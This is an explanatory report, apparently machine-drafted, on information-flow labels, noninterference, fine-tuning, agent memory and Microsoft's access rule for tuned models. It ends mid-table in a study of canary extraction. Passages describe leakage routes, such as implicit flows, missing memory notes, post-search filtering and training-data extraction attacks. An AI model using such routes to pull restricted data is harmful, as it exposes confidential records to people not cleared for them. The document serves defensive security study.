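# Whether Information Flow Labels Survive Fine-Tuning and Persistent Agent Memory

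## Security labels, fine-tuning and agent memory

Information flow control is the branch of computer security that governs where data may go after a program has read it. Ordinary access control determines whether a person or program may open a file, but doesn't limit what happens to the contents afterwards. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrates this gap with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a confidential file. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and, as its creator, give Harry access. The leak can happen even if Dick is loyal, because a text editor supplied by Harry could make the copy without Dick's knowledge. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, note that encryption doesn't directly enforce information flow policies either.

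Systems usually control the flow of information by attaching labels to data. A label specifies who may read the data or how far it may be trusted, and anything derived from the data inherits the label. The method was developed in the 1970s for military computers, where data sat in files and programs moved it by explicit instructions. Fine-tuning and agent memory, two newer ways of keeping data, don't fit this design well. Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on new data, such as a company's own documents, which changes the numbers inside the model. Agent memory stores material from one session so that an assistant built on such a model can use it in later ones. In both cases, the system may keep using information from a document long after the document and its label are no longer present.

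### Labels and the join

In a hypothetical firm with 160 documents, 100 are public, 40 belong to Finance and 20 belong to HR. Asha may read all of them, Ben may read the public and Finance documents, and Carla may read the public and HR documents. All three use the same assistant, which has a memory.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the standard formal account of labels. It uses a set of security classes (the possible labels), a relation that fixes which class may flow into which, and an operation that gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. In this model, information flows from A to B whenever information associated with A affects the value of information associated with B, even if nothing is copied word for word.

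In the firm, a label can be the set of departments whose permission a reader needs. Data may flow from label A to label B when B includes every department in A, so that the destination is at least as restrictive as the source.

| Label | What carries it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (public) | 100 documents | Asha, Ben, Carla |
| {Finance} | 40 documents | Asha, Ben |
| {HR} | 20 documents | Asha, Carla |
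| {Finance, HR} | no document at first; anything derived from both departments | Asha |

Suppose Asha asks the assistant what a planned reorganisation will cost. The assistant reads an HR list of the posts the firm plans to cut and a Finance budget, then writes a two-sentence estimate. The estimate's label is the join (⊔) of the two source labels, which here is their union: {HR} ⊔ {Finance} = {Finance, HR}. Neither Ben nor Carla may read the estimate, although each of them could open one of the two sources. If the assistant had also read ten public documents, the label would be the same, because public documents have an empty label and joining with the empty set adds nothing.

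Denning requires the join to be a *least upper bound*. Both inputs must be able to flow into it, and it must be able to flow anywhere that both inputs could. The first condition prevents leaks. If a system allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, anyone could bypass the ban by setting b to zero. The second condition keeps the join from being more restrictive than necessary. Flow must also be transitive, so if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C. This makes the scheme workable, because a long computation is safe whenever each of its steps is safe.

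Neither {Finance} nor {HR} contains the other, so there is no order between them. A finite set of labels with a lowest member and a join for every pair is a lattice, hence Denning's title. Lattices grow quickly, and ten departments give 1,024 possible labels. Few matter in practice. Sandhu describes a lattice based on military practice that used 21 of 1,024 possible labels.

### Secrecy and trustworthiness

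*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) set out the best-known model for confidentiality. The model labels each file, and each program running for a user, with a classification and a set of need-to-know categories. In Sandhu's restatement, a program may read a file only if the program's label is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label is at least as high as the program's. The second rule stops Harry's editor, which runs with Dick's clearance, from writing to anything that Harry can open.

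The write rule applies to programs but not to people. A cleared officer may write an unclassified letter because the organisation trusts the officer to leave the secrets out. It can't trust a program in the same way, because the program may contain hidden code. For this rule, an AI assistant counts as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, argues that designers should treat the model behind an agent as an untrusted component, however it was trained. The rule is severe when applied to the firm, because an assistant that runs with both of Asha's permissions may write only to places that require both.

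Information flow labels can also protect integrity. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which set out Kenneth Biba's model, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Almost any program may read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it, because emergency logistics depend on its accuracy. A single security level cannot express both requirements. Biba therefore added a separate integrity label with the permitted direction of flow reversed, so low-integrity data must not flow into anything of high integrity.

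Sandhu points out that the integrity lattice is mathematically the confidentiality lattice turned upside down. A system can enforce both by giving every item two labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. If it used a single label for both, each program could read and write only at its own level. In the firm, a supplier's brochure filed among the public documents has low secrecy and, because an outsider wrote it, low trustworthiness. If the assistant reads the brochure and then drafts a payment instruction, the draft carries a taint, a label that marks data as derived from an untrusted or sensitive source. An outsider may have chosen the account number in the draft, even though no secret has leaked.

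Biba also worked out what happens when a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, which is roughly how software that tracks labels during an agent's session behaves. In the MITRE report, Biba admits that this rule leads to "rather disagreeable behavior". A program that reads something less trustworthy can lose the ability to modify files it needs to change, and only a restart restores it. In a variant that also lowers the level of written files, careless programs eventually reduce everything to the lowest level. The labels then show that contamination may have happened but do not prevent it.

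### Why labels tighten, and declassification

The same drift affects confidentiality. A join contains everything in its inputs, so further computation never makes a label less restrictive. If the assistant summarises all 160 documents, the summary carries {Finance, HR} even if it contains only the office address. Some early systems that Denning reviews went further and never lowered a file's label, even after a program had overwritten the contents with something harmless.

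Data can move down the lattice through declassification, the deliberate and authorised relaxation of a label. Asha might read the cost estimate, decide that Ben needs the total, and relabel that one figure {Finance}. Who holds this authority depends on policy. Some systems reserve it for a security officer, and others give it to whoever owns the data. Declassification conflicts with the lattice's requirement that permitted flows be transitive. In Sandhu's example, secret data may flow to a sanitising program, and from that program to the public, but not directly from secret to public. Designers therefore usually handle declassification as an exception outside the model.

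Tightening a label can also leak information. Denning notes that when a system raises a file's label, people with lower clearance can no longer see the file, and they can infer something from its disappearance. If the assistant changed a public project plan's label to {HR} whenever the project appeared on the list of cuts, Ben could learn the list by watching which plans disappeared.

### Noninterference and indirect flows

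Labels are bookkeeping, and bookkeeping can be wrong. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated the condition that it is supposed to secure. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does with certain commands has no effect on what the second group can see. Formally, take any sequence of commands w, and let p(w) be the same sequence with the first group's commands struck out. Every user u in the second group must then get the same output in both cases:

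output(u, w) = output(u, p(w))

Put in terms of data, changing what a reader may not see changes nothing that the reader can observe. For the firm this means that someone could rewrite all 20 HR documents and Ben would get the same answer to every question. The condition is far stricter than a ban on quoting HR documents. (Carrying it over to a trained model takes some care, and the next section does so.)

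It is strict because decisions can also reveal information. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program transfers data from one place to another, from implicit flows, in which data determines whether another operation happens. Suppose Ben asks whether to renew an office lease, and the assistant recommends waiting only if Ben's team is on the HR list. A recommendation to wait contains no HR text, but it reveals that his team is on the list.

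Implicit flows can defeat a tracker that updates labels as a program runs. Denning reproduces a short program, due to J. S. Fenton, in which *a* is a secret yes-or-no fact:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

When *a* is true, the first test fails, so *c* stays false and keeps its public label. The second test then succeeds and sets *b* to true. Because that test depends only on *c*, *b* is public too. When *a* is false, *c* becomes true and takes the secret label, so the second test fails and *b* stays false and public. In both cases, *b* ends up equal to the secret but has a public label. The tracker misses this leak because it updates labels only when an assignment runs, and here a skipped assignment also reveals the secret.

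Denning's fix is to analyse the program beforehand, find everything that either branch could write, and raise those labels whichever branch runs. This requires program text with visible branches. A language model has no equivalent, since nobody can list the sentences it would have written if the HR file had been different. That leaves the cautious approach Sandhu recommends for any program whose workings are unknown, which is to assume that every possible flow occurred. Under that assumption, everything the model writes after reading an HR file takes the HR label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the alternative, separating the contributions of different sources inside the model, as an open research challenge.

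### What fine-tuning does to a labelled document

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training compares those probabilities with the text that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that the real continuation becomes more probable. If θ stands for all the weights, x for a batch of text, L for the loss (a measure of how poor the predictions were) and η for the size of the step, one update is

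θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; x)

Fine-tuning repeats this update on new text, starting from a model already trained on a large amount of general text. The developer then deploys θ without the documents.

By Denning's rule, label(θ_new) = label(θ_old) ⊔ label(x), because the new weights are computed from the old weights and the batch x. Once the firm has trained on all 160 documents, the weights are labeled {Finance, HR}. That label is correct as a worst case, but it bars two of the three employees from using the assistant.

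Labeling each weight separately would not help much. An engineer could keep a table with one label per weight, much as Denning's fuller model allows tags on individual memory locations. But a single document normally changes nearly all the trainable weights. Almost every row of the table would be labeled {Finance} after the first Finance document, and {Finance, HR} after the first HR document. A weight is a single number produced by many small adjustments, so it has no field for a label, and no part of it belongs to one document.

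*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that wants a code-completion model trained on its own repositories. If the company trains on all of them, employees may learn about code they have no permission to see, but if it trains only on the repositories open to everyone, the model is worse.

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that training adjusts while the base model stays fixed. In the common low-rank form, a layer whose weights form a d × d matrix W uses W + BA instead, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W has 16,777,216 numbers and the adapter has 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter is a separate file, so it can carry its own label. An adapter trained only on the 40 Finance documents, on top of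 a public base model, is labelled {Finance}. An adapter trained on Finance and HR documents together mixes them as thoroughly as a whole model would, and is no easier to divide.

The firm could also keep its restricted documents out of the weights and have the assistant fetch them when needed. Tiwari and colleagues observe that existing access controls largely suffice for this, because the material is still stored as documents to which those controls apply. They still expect fine-tuning to be useful for style, specialist vocabulary and large bodies of material that would be costly to supply with every question.

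### Four kinds of agent memory

An agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as search or email, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Its short-term memory ends with the session, but its long-term memory persists and affects later sessions. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) built an email assistant with four interchangeable memory designs that together cover most of those in use.

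The simplest kind of agent memory has no separate store. It keeps the full history in the context window, which is the text the model can take in at once. When the window is full, the oldest text drops out. Anything still in the window can affect everything the model writes. Asha's cost estimate would stay there with later text, including a question from Ben if the firm kept one history for all three employees.

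Another design splits past conversation into chunks (512 characters each in this case) and stores each chunk with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every new message, the software retrieves the eight chunks closest in meaning and adds them to the model's context. Each chunk is verbatim text, so it can keep its source's label if the software recorded it. A chunk that spans the end of an HR passage and the start of a Finance passage needs the join of the two labels.

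The third is an explicit list of notes, which the agent adds to when a user asks it to remember something. People can read and check the list. But the whole list goes into the model's standing instructions at every turn, so if Asha and Ben share an assistant, a note from Asha's session would reach Ben unless something filtered the list by label first.

In the fourth, a model extracts the facts. The open-source package Mem0 has a language model distil each turn of conversation into short statements, and later retrieves the ten most relevant. The model also merges duplicates and resolves contradictions with existing entries. "The Leeds office closes in March" might therefore be based on an HR document from one session and a Finance document from another. This is a derived entry, meaning one the model wrote from other content. Mem0 keeps a history of where its entries came from, but software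 must still look up the labels of those sources and join them to produce a label for the entry.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four ways entries get written to an agent's memory. The agent can follow an explicit instruction to save something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, summarise automatically when the context window fills or a session ends, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The instruction fixes the content only in the first case; in the others, what is kept and how it is worded depend on the model's judgement. The researchers find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from.

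Computer scientists faced an earlier form of this problem in the 1970s, with services that handled one customer's data after another's. Denning reports that the usual solution was to make the service retain nothing between customers. Flow control was meant to be more flexible, letting the service keep whatever was not confidential. But when Denning split Fenton's program across two processes that run one after the other, it still leaked, because the second process starts with no record of what the first had read. An agent's sessions can leak in the same way. If the assistant, working for Asha, saves a public note saying "hiring may proceed" only when the HR list is empty, then Ben's session next week can learn from the note's absence that the list is not empty, and there is no label to check because the note doesn't exist.

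## When a label counts as having survived

Inspecting labels can't settle whether a label has survived, because the note that the assistant never saves leaks information without leaving an entry to label. The test has to concern what a reader receives. Noninterference is such a test, but its classical form is about commands typed into a shared computer. In fine-tuning, the restricted material arrives as training data, perhaps months before anyone asks a question, so noninterference needs to be restated.

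### Noninterference for a trained model

Tiwari and colleagues supply the restatement. They divide the training data D into m security domains, d₁ to d_m, where a security domain is a set of records that all require the same permissions to read. Each user has an access policy a, which lists the domains that user may read. Two training sets D and D′ agree for the user, written D =ₐ D′, if every domain on the list is identical in both. The other domains may differ in any way at all. Let M_D(a, x) be the probability distribution over answers that a model trained on D gives to query x under policy a. The model satisfies noninterference for a if, for every query x and every such pair of training sets,

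D =ₐ D′ ⟹ M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

This version replaces the commands in Goguen and Meseguer's with the training set, and the single output with a distribution, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Rare leaks therefore count, so the model fails if the HR files raise the chance of some answer to Ben from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, or if they change only where an answer stops.

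For the firm, the domains are public, Finance and HR, and Ben's policy covers public and Finance. Imagine that someone rewrites the 20 HR documents, trains the model again in the same way, and puts every question Ben could ask to both versions. The HR label has survived, as far as Ben is concerned, if all the distributions match. (Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents. The comparison has to hold these fixed or average over them, since otherwise two runs on identical files could fail.)

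Deleting the HR documents altogether is a permitted change, so Ben must get the same answers he would get from a model never trained on those documents.

The definition doesn't mention labels, so a model can satisfy or fail it whether the developer has kept perfect records of them or lost them all.

Integrity has a matching condition. *Wanilla* (2025), which presents an analysis tool for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers run, treats noninterference as covering both confidentiality and integrity. An attacker must not be able to learn secrets by observing public outputs or alter trusted state by changing untrusted inputs. For a model, the integrity condition means that any output the firm relies on, such as a payment instruction, must stay the same when an outsider rewrites the untrusted documents and the trusted ones are unchanged.

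### The matching condition for a memory store

For agent memory, a test that only compares two stores is too weak because it misses leaks caused by wrong labels. The test requires Ben to get the same answers from both stores if the entries he may read are the same in both. Suppose the assistant summarises an HR file and wrongly marks the summary as public. If both stores contain the summary and the other entries Ben may read are also the same, his answers match and the test passes, even though HR information has reached him.

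The comparison has to begin earlier, with what went into the sessions. Let H be the full history of inputs, meaning every message, document and tool result, each with the label it had on arrival. Let A_H be the assistant together with whatever memory that history left behind. The condition is then

H =ₐ H′ ⟹ A_H(a, x) = A_H′(a, x)

for every query x in any later session. This version catches the mislabelled summary, because a different HR file would have produced a different summary. It catches the missing note for the same reason. It also catches a less obvious leak in retrieval. If the software finds the eight closest chunks in the whole store and only then removes those that Ben may not read, he may be left with three. With other HR documents in the store he might have had all eight, so the restricted chunks have changed his answer without his seeing them. Filtering the store before the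 search avoids this.

Designers can prove a condition of this sort for a suitably built system. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a noninterference theorem for content that a policy excludes from an archive, where the system chooses from a finite set of actions. The theorem describes a sufficient architecture, which language models don't have by default. Having software check the final action doesn't extend the theorem to a freely written essay. The theorem also doesn't cover the confidentiality of a trained model, and encrypting the archive wouldn't change that, because training uses the decrypted text.

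### Present, correct and enforced

A label helps meet these conditions only if it is present on whatever now holds the information, it is correct, and something enforces it. Any of these can fail while the other two hold.

A label is missing if the firm trains a model on HR documents and saves the weights in a folder that all staff can open. The HR documents still have their labels, but the weights file, which now holds some of their information, has none.

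A label is incorrect if it omits a domain that could have affected the result, such as when the weights carry {Finance} after training on both departments. The mistake may also predate the training. Microsoft's *FineACL*, a research project on access control for models and agents, includes work on extraction attacks that arise from badly administered access control lists (which record the people and groups allowed to read each document). If someone in HR accidentally shares a salary file with the whole firm, Ben will learn the salaries even if every later step follows its label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy is what the organisation wanted.

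Enforcement needs a reference monitor, the security term for a component that checks every request against the policy and can refuse it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the reference monitor, the labels and the software that propagates them among the parts of a system that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold. The model is not one of those parts. Telling the assistant in its instructions that the user is Ben, and that Ben may not see HR material, therefore gives it a label that is present and correct but not enforced. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which evaluates how well language models follow access rules when they write database queries, notes that a model has no built-in notion of who is asking and may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Models can appear to respect access boundaries and then fail on real data or detailed policy conditions.

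When all three requirements hold, noninterference nearly follows. A correct label means that only the domains it names could have affected the item. Enforcement means that Ben receives only items whose labels he is cleared for. Changing the HR files therefore can't change anything he receives, except for refusals. If the contents of an HR file determine whether the system refuses him, he can learn something about those contents from the refusal.

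Some researchers use a looser standard. *Permit* (2026), which controls a model by intervening in its internal representations as it generates text, starts from the requirement that users with different permissions receive different, authorisation-compliant answers to the same input. This standard is much easier to test because a person can check an answer for compliance by reading it. But the advice to Ben about his lease would probably pass because it contains no HR text, even though it fails under noninterference.

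### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves only the join

The argument that a fine-tuned model must carry the combined label of everything it was trained on has four premises.

1. A label on a model is safe only if everyone it admits gets answers that satisfy noninterference.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning uses all the training records to adjust one shared set of weights.
3. The finished model computes every answer from those weights, by the same procedure whoever is asking.
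4. For each domain in the training data, some change to its documents would change some answer.

A reader who lacks permission for even one of the domains therefore must not have access to the model. The only safe label is the join of all the domains' labels, which for the firm is {Finance, HR}.

The premise about shared weights describes the training update. Tiwari and colleagues also observe that today's models mix information from all their training data and can't selectively use part of it. The premise about a common procedure holds even if a developer puts the user's name in the prompt, because the name is more text for the same weights to process and doesn't remove the HR files from them.

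The claim that some change would alter some answer is easy to support, though it sounds the most ambitious. Noninterference must hold for every alternative training set, so one counterexample disproves it. With any training method that teaches the model anything, replacing the 20 HR documents with many copies of the sentence "The Leeds office closes on 3 March" would make the model more likely to finish "The Leeds office closes on" with that date.

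There is a further consequence for the firm. If the model ignores who is asking, Asha and Ben get the same distribution for the same question:

M_D(a_Asha, x) = M_D(a_Ben, x)

Training on the HR files can't improve Asha's answers without also changing Ben's, and any such change is a violation for Ben. No training setting can remove this conflict, because the benefit to Asha and the leak to Ben are the same change in the same distribution.

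In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe a practical form of the conflict involving regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a model from fitting individual examples too closely. They argue that regularisation strong enough to stop a model learning restricted information on the scale of a department would severely reduce the model's value to the people allowed to have that information.

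A designer can avoid the conclusion only by making one of the premises false. Tiwari and colleagues do this by training separate parameters for each domain, so that the computation differs between readers. Otherwise, the designer has to accept the join and control who gets the model.

Most of Ben's questions might get practically the same answers with or without the HR files, so the argument doesn't show that every answer leaks. But a label has to hold for any question a reader asks, and nobody can list the safe questions in advance.

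### Is the join too strict?

One file in a training set of many thousands barely changes the weights, but it may still affect a model's answers about what the file contains. A file that contains a password might leave the answers almost unchanged except when the prompt concerns that password, and an attacker would choose that prompt. A label also usually protects more than one file. If eight of the 20 HR documents mention the closure in Leeds, their effects on the model's answers about the closure accumulate.

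The same difficulty affects differential privacy, which defines negligible influence precisely. Adding or removing one record may change the distribution of outputs by at most a bounded amount. Bhatt and colleagues object that restricted business information is often spread across large groups of related records, while the standard guarantee covers one record at a time. Protecting a whole group weakens the bound in proportion to the group's size, and in the Reddit data that Tiwari and colleagues used, each security domain held between 3,000 and 900,000 samples.

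The objection is more persuasive against exact equality. A difference in the ninth decimal place of a probability violates the definition, although nobody could realistically detect it by asking questions. Tiwari and colleagues offer a generalised definition that allows for probabilistic protection. But any tolerance above zero permits some flow from HR to Ben. In a label system, that is a declassification, and the decision belongs to whoever has authority over the HR files, not to the engineer who picks the training settings.

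Another proposal is to accept the influence and trace it afterwards. Software would estimate which training files contributed to each answer and label the answer accordingly. Because almost every file has changed almost every trainable weight, the estimate will usually be a ranking of all 160 documents, with no natural cut-off. The firm would have to choose one, which again means setting a tolerance. Existing data loss prevention tools don't solve the problem either. They scan outgoing text for patterns such as account numbers, and Bhatt and colleagues note that they can't detect whether an answer came from training data that the user may not read.

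In principle, the firm could trace an answer exactly by retraining the model without the HR files and comparing the answers. But the retrained model would be safe for Ben, so the firm could just give him that one. The firm would also still have to decide what to do with an answer that depends on HR files. If the system blocks it, Ben learns that those files bear on his question.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that verbatim copying is not the only form of leakage that matters, although much of the research has looked for training text that models repeat word for word. Because fine-tuning is meant to absorb general features of the training material, a model can disclose restricted content in paraphrase, including an entire strategy, without repeating a sentence of the original. They also stress that companies need to protect internal policies, strategic plans and confidential communications between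 departments, as well as names and identity numbers.

A milder version of this objection is harder to dismiss. A model may learn from the HR files which posts the firm plans to cut, and also that HR begins its letters with "Dear colleague". Noninterference forbids both equally because it doesn't measure harm, although only the first would worry anyone. HR could clear some sample letters for release and let the firm train on those, but it would have to clear them before training, while they are still separate from the list of cuts.

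### Restricting the model to people cleared for all of it

Bhatt and colleagues build on the join. They divide the usual defences into those that clean the training data, filter the output or alter the training process. For instance, removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, and scrubbing removes names and other personal details. All of these defences make a leak less likely or limit its size, but none prevents leaks altogether. The researchers want a deterministic rule, one that gives the same protection every time, whatever the model does.

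Their rule is that a company may give a fine-tuned model to a user only if the user is authorised to read every document in the fine-tuning set. It assumes that the starting model was trained on public data. Conversely, a company that wants a model for a particular group of people must train it only on documents that all of them can read. (The same paper applies the principle to documents that an assistant fetches while answering, where it has to cover everyone involved in the interaction.)

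The rule gives noninterference for a fixed group of users almost immediately. If Ben may read every training document, any two collections that contain the same files he may read also contain the same training set, so the same training procedure produces the same model. The proof needs no assumptions about what the model memorises or how clever the attacker is, which is a considerable advantage over defences that depend on anticipating particular attacks.

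To find suitable combinations of documents and readers, the researchers draw a graph with documents on one side and readers on the other. A reader may be a single person or a group, such as everyone in Finance. A line joins each document to every reader on its access list. The graph is bipartite, meaning that lines run only between the two sides. The company needs a set of documents and a set of readers in which every document is joined to every reader. This is called a *biclique*, and any biclique gives a model that satisfies the rule.

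There are usually many bicliques to choose from. Adding documents makes a model more knowledgeable but tends to reduce the number of people who can use it. If an administrator names the intended readers, the choice is easy, because they can go through the documents once and keep those that all of the readers can open. If the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the most lines, calculated as the number of documents multiplied by the number of readers.

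Finding that maximum is NP-complete. There is no known method that is fast on every large graph, and the exact algorithms that exist become expensive when the graph is dense, as company graphs often are. The researchers therefore use a shortcut:

1. List the distinct access lists that occur among the documents.
2. For each list, collect every document that everyone on it can read.
3. Add any other readers who can open all of those documents.
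4. Discard the result if it has too few documents or too few readers, according to minimums set beforehand.
5. Of the combinations that remain, choose the one with the largest product of documents and readers.

In the worst case, the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of documents. The shortcut is certain to find the true maximum if the readers in that maximum match one of the access lists and the minimums don't exclude it. Bhatt and colleagues think this is likely in large companies, where a few access lists typically govern many files.

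Their initial version is part of Copilot Tuning, a Microsoft product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own files for use in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft's documentation, the person building the model names the security groups that should have access. The software leaves out any file those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would let it use more of the material. After tuning, only members of the chosen groups can use the model in agents.

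In *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning*, Chandra (2025) described the check as a way "to minimize the possibility of data oversharing". In the research paper, Chandra and co-authors made the stronger claim that the rule provably prevents leakage. The weaker wording better describes a real deployment, because the proof assumes that the access lists are right. Bhatt and colleagues leave detecting wrong lists and handling lists that change after training to future work.

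Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a broader tuning system in June. The new system keeps the rule that only people who could see the underlying data may use a model built from it, but it can also learn from material such as transcripts and records of how employees work. The rule will be harder to apply to this material, since a private conversation with an assistant may have only one authorised reader, and training on it would produce a model that only that person could use. According to a Microsoft notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the company planned to pause new tuning in Copilot Tuning by 20 August 2026 and move the feature to another product, with general availability beginning in December. Agents that already used fine-tuned models were to keep working.

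### What the count selects in the example firm

The firm's graph has 420 lines, of which 300 are for the public documents, 80 for Finance and 40 for HR. Four bicliques can't be enlarged without breaking the rule.

| Who gets the model | Training documents | Document–reader pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Asha, Ben and Carla | 100 public | 300 |
| Asha and Ben | 100 public, 40 Finance | 280 |
| Asha and Carla | 100 public, 20 HR | 240 |
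| Asha | all 160 | 160 |

The shortcut finds the first three rows because each matches an access list in the firm. It leaves out Asha alone because no document is open only to her. That is harmless here but could matter elsewhere. For example, a firm might have ten public documents, three departments with 50 documents and one employee each, and a director who can read everything. Giving the director alone all 160 documents scores 160, but the best combination the shortcut can find is one department's employee and the director, with 60 documents and a score of 120. In practice, a company would probably set a minimum number of readers that ruled out a model for one person.

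The winner in the example firm is the all-staff model, which contains no restricted documents. This is partly a result of the way of counting. Suppose a company has n readers and p public documents, and that k of the readers can also open r restricted ones. Including the restricted documents raises the score only if k(p + r) is greater than np, or

r > p(n − k)/k

Finance would therefore need more than 50 documents to win, but it has only 40. In a company of 5,000 people with a Finance department of 50, Finance would need more than 99 times as many documents as the public collection. Counting each security group as one reader reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

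Small changes to the scoring reverse the result. If the firm requires at least 120 training documents, the all-staff model is ruled out and the public and Finance combination wins. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that future versions could give more weight to important documents. If each restricted document counted for slightly more than 1.25 public ones, the Finance combination would also win. The result is therefore little help in deciding whether the firm ought to train on restricted material. An administrator who knows that Asha and Ben need a model for budgeting should name them and skip the search.

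Naming the readers also prevents a small leak. If the HR collection grew from 20 documents to 51, the combination of public and HR documents would score 302 and replace the all-staff model. Ben would lose his access and could infer that HR had added documents. Each candidate model satisfies the rule, but the automatic choice between them depends on documents that Ben may not know about.

The example also shows that noninterference is not enough for a label to count as having survived. The all-staff model satisfies it for both restricted labels because it was never trained on a restricted document, and an untrained model would satisfy it too. It would be odd to say that the HR label survived fine-tuning that used no HR documents. The label must therefore also meet a second condition, use, which requires that some change to the restricted data change some answer for at least one reader cleared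 for that data. The model for Asha and Ben can meet both conditions for Finance. The all-staff model meets only noninterference, and an ordinary model trained on everything and given to all three employees meets only use.

Companies will lose different amounts by training only on public data. Tiwari and colleagues compared GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, before and after fine-tuning on each of 50 Reddit communities, which represented security domains. The fine-tuned versions consistently predicted the text better. Microsoft reports that Frontier Tuning raised successful task completion in its own HR department from 13 to 87 per cent. That figure covers HR work in general, so it doesn't show how much restricted files contributed, but it suggests that knowledge held by one department can be very useful.

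The rule allows a company to have more than one model. The example firm could train one for each of its three employees on everything that person may read, which would use all 420 document–reader pairs. But Bhatt and colleagues consider a model for every user prohibitively expensive, and Tiwari and colleagues point out that m domains can require up to 2^m models, one for each possible access policy. A company would need only the models that match someone's actual permissions, but there could still be many of them.

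Even then, the rule would protect only confidentiality. An access list records who may read a document, not who wrote it or how far to trust it. The supplier's brochure is one of the firm's 100 public documents, so it passes every access check and is used to train every model in the table, where it could taint a payment instruction. To prevent that, the firm would need a second graph linking each document to the actions it is trusted to influence, and could use a model for payments only if every document in its training set were trusted for payments.

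## Influence, membership and extraction in fine-tuned models

The supplier's brochure could change a payment instruction even if the model never repeats a phrase from it in an answer. Most tests of fine-tuned models check for something different, such as whether the model repeats a phone number from its training data, so a model can pass and still write the wrong account number. Separating three facts about a training record helps show which labels a test bears on.

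### Three facts about a training record

A record has *influenced* a model if training without it would have changed the distribution of the model's answers to some question. Its *membership* is detectable if someone who already has the record, or a good guess at it, can tell from the model's behaviour that the developer trained on it. An attack that attempts this is called membership inference. *Extraction* means recovering a record's content from the model's output without already having that content.

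Nobody can detect or extract a record that had no influence, because the model would be the same without it. But a record that did influence the model may still be impossible to detect or extract. If the firm fine-tunes on all 160 documents, practically every one influences the weights, though the model will never output most of their sentences. Attackers can't extract everything a model has memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) draws a similar distinction between memorisation, which concerns what the weights store, and extraction, which concerns what the model outputs.

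| Fact | How someone could show it | Labels it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Retrain without the record and find an answer that changes | Integrity labels, and confidentiality labels held to strict noninterference |
| Membership | Hold the record and tell from the model that it was in the training data | Labels that hide whether a record exists or belongs to a collection |
| Extraction | Start without the content and recover it from the model's answers | Confidentiality labels on content, even under a loose standard |

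Sometimes the fact that a record was in a model's training data is itself sensitive. Drawing on work on medical AI by Knolle and colleagues, Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, gives the example of a model trained only on patients with one disease. Anyone who shows that a person's record was in the training data has shown that the person has the disease. The same problem would arise if the firm's HR department fine-tuned a model on its disciplinary files. Ben might already have a copy of a colleague's complaint letter. If he could establish that HR's model was trained on it, he would learn that the complaint led to a case, even though the model had output nothing he hadn't already read. The same test would reveal nothing if applied to the office handbook, which everyone knows the firm used.

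The methods for measuring all this predate today's assistants. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) planted invented secrets, known as canaries, in training data and measured how much more probability a model assigned to them than to similar secrets absent from the data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and used membership tests to pick out the passages most likely to be copies of training data. Membership testing and extraction are easy to confuse because the first was a step in the second.

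### How often a secret has to appear

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) asked how many times an email address or phone number must appear in fine-tuning data before an outsider can extract it from the model. They tested four open models with one to two billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B and VaultGemma-1B. VaultGemma's developers had used differential privacy throughout pretraining.

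The fine-tuning set contained 75,000 ordinary examples. The task in each was to identify the topic of a news story, judge how two sentences were logically related (a standard test called MNLI), or list the personal details in a passage. The set also included 800 canaries, which were passages that stopped just before an address or number, with the missing value as the correct answer. Two hundred canaries appeared once, and smaller groups appeared 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The researchers held out another 1,000 canaries, made the same way, for comparison.

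Noor and colleagues trained an adapter on each model for three passes through the data, so a canary listed as appearing 50 times was shown to the model 150 times. They ran everything with three random seeds. Their attacker knows the text that comes before the secret and sees only the model's answers. An extraction counts if the exact address or number appears in an answer. Knowing the preceding text is a strong assumption for a stranger, but a more plausible one for a colleague who has a redacted copy of the file.

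The table gives the percentage of canaries the attack recovered, by number of repetitions. In the clipped runs, the researchers limited how far any single example could move the weights.

| Model and training | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
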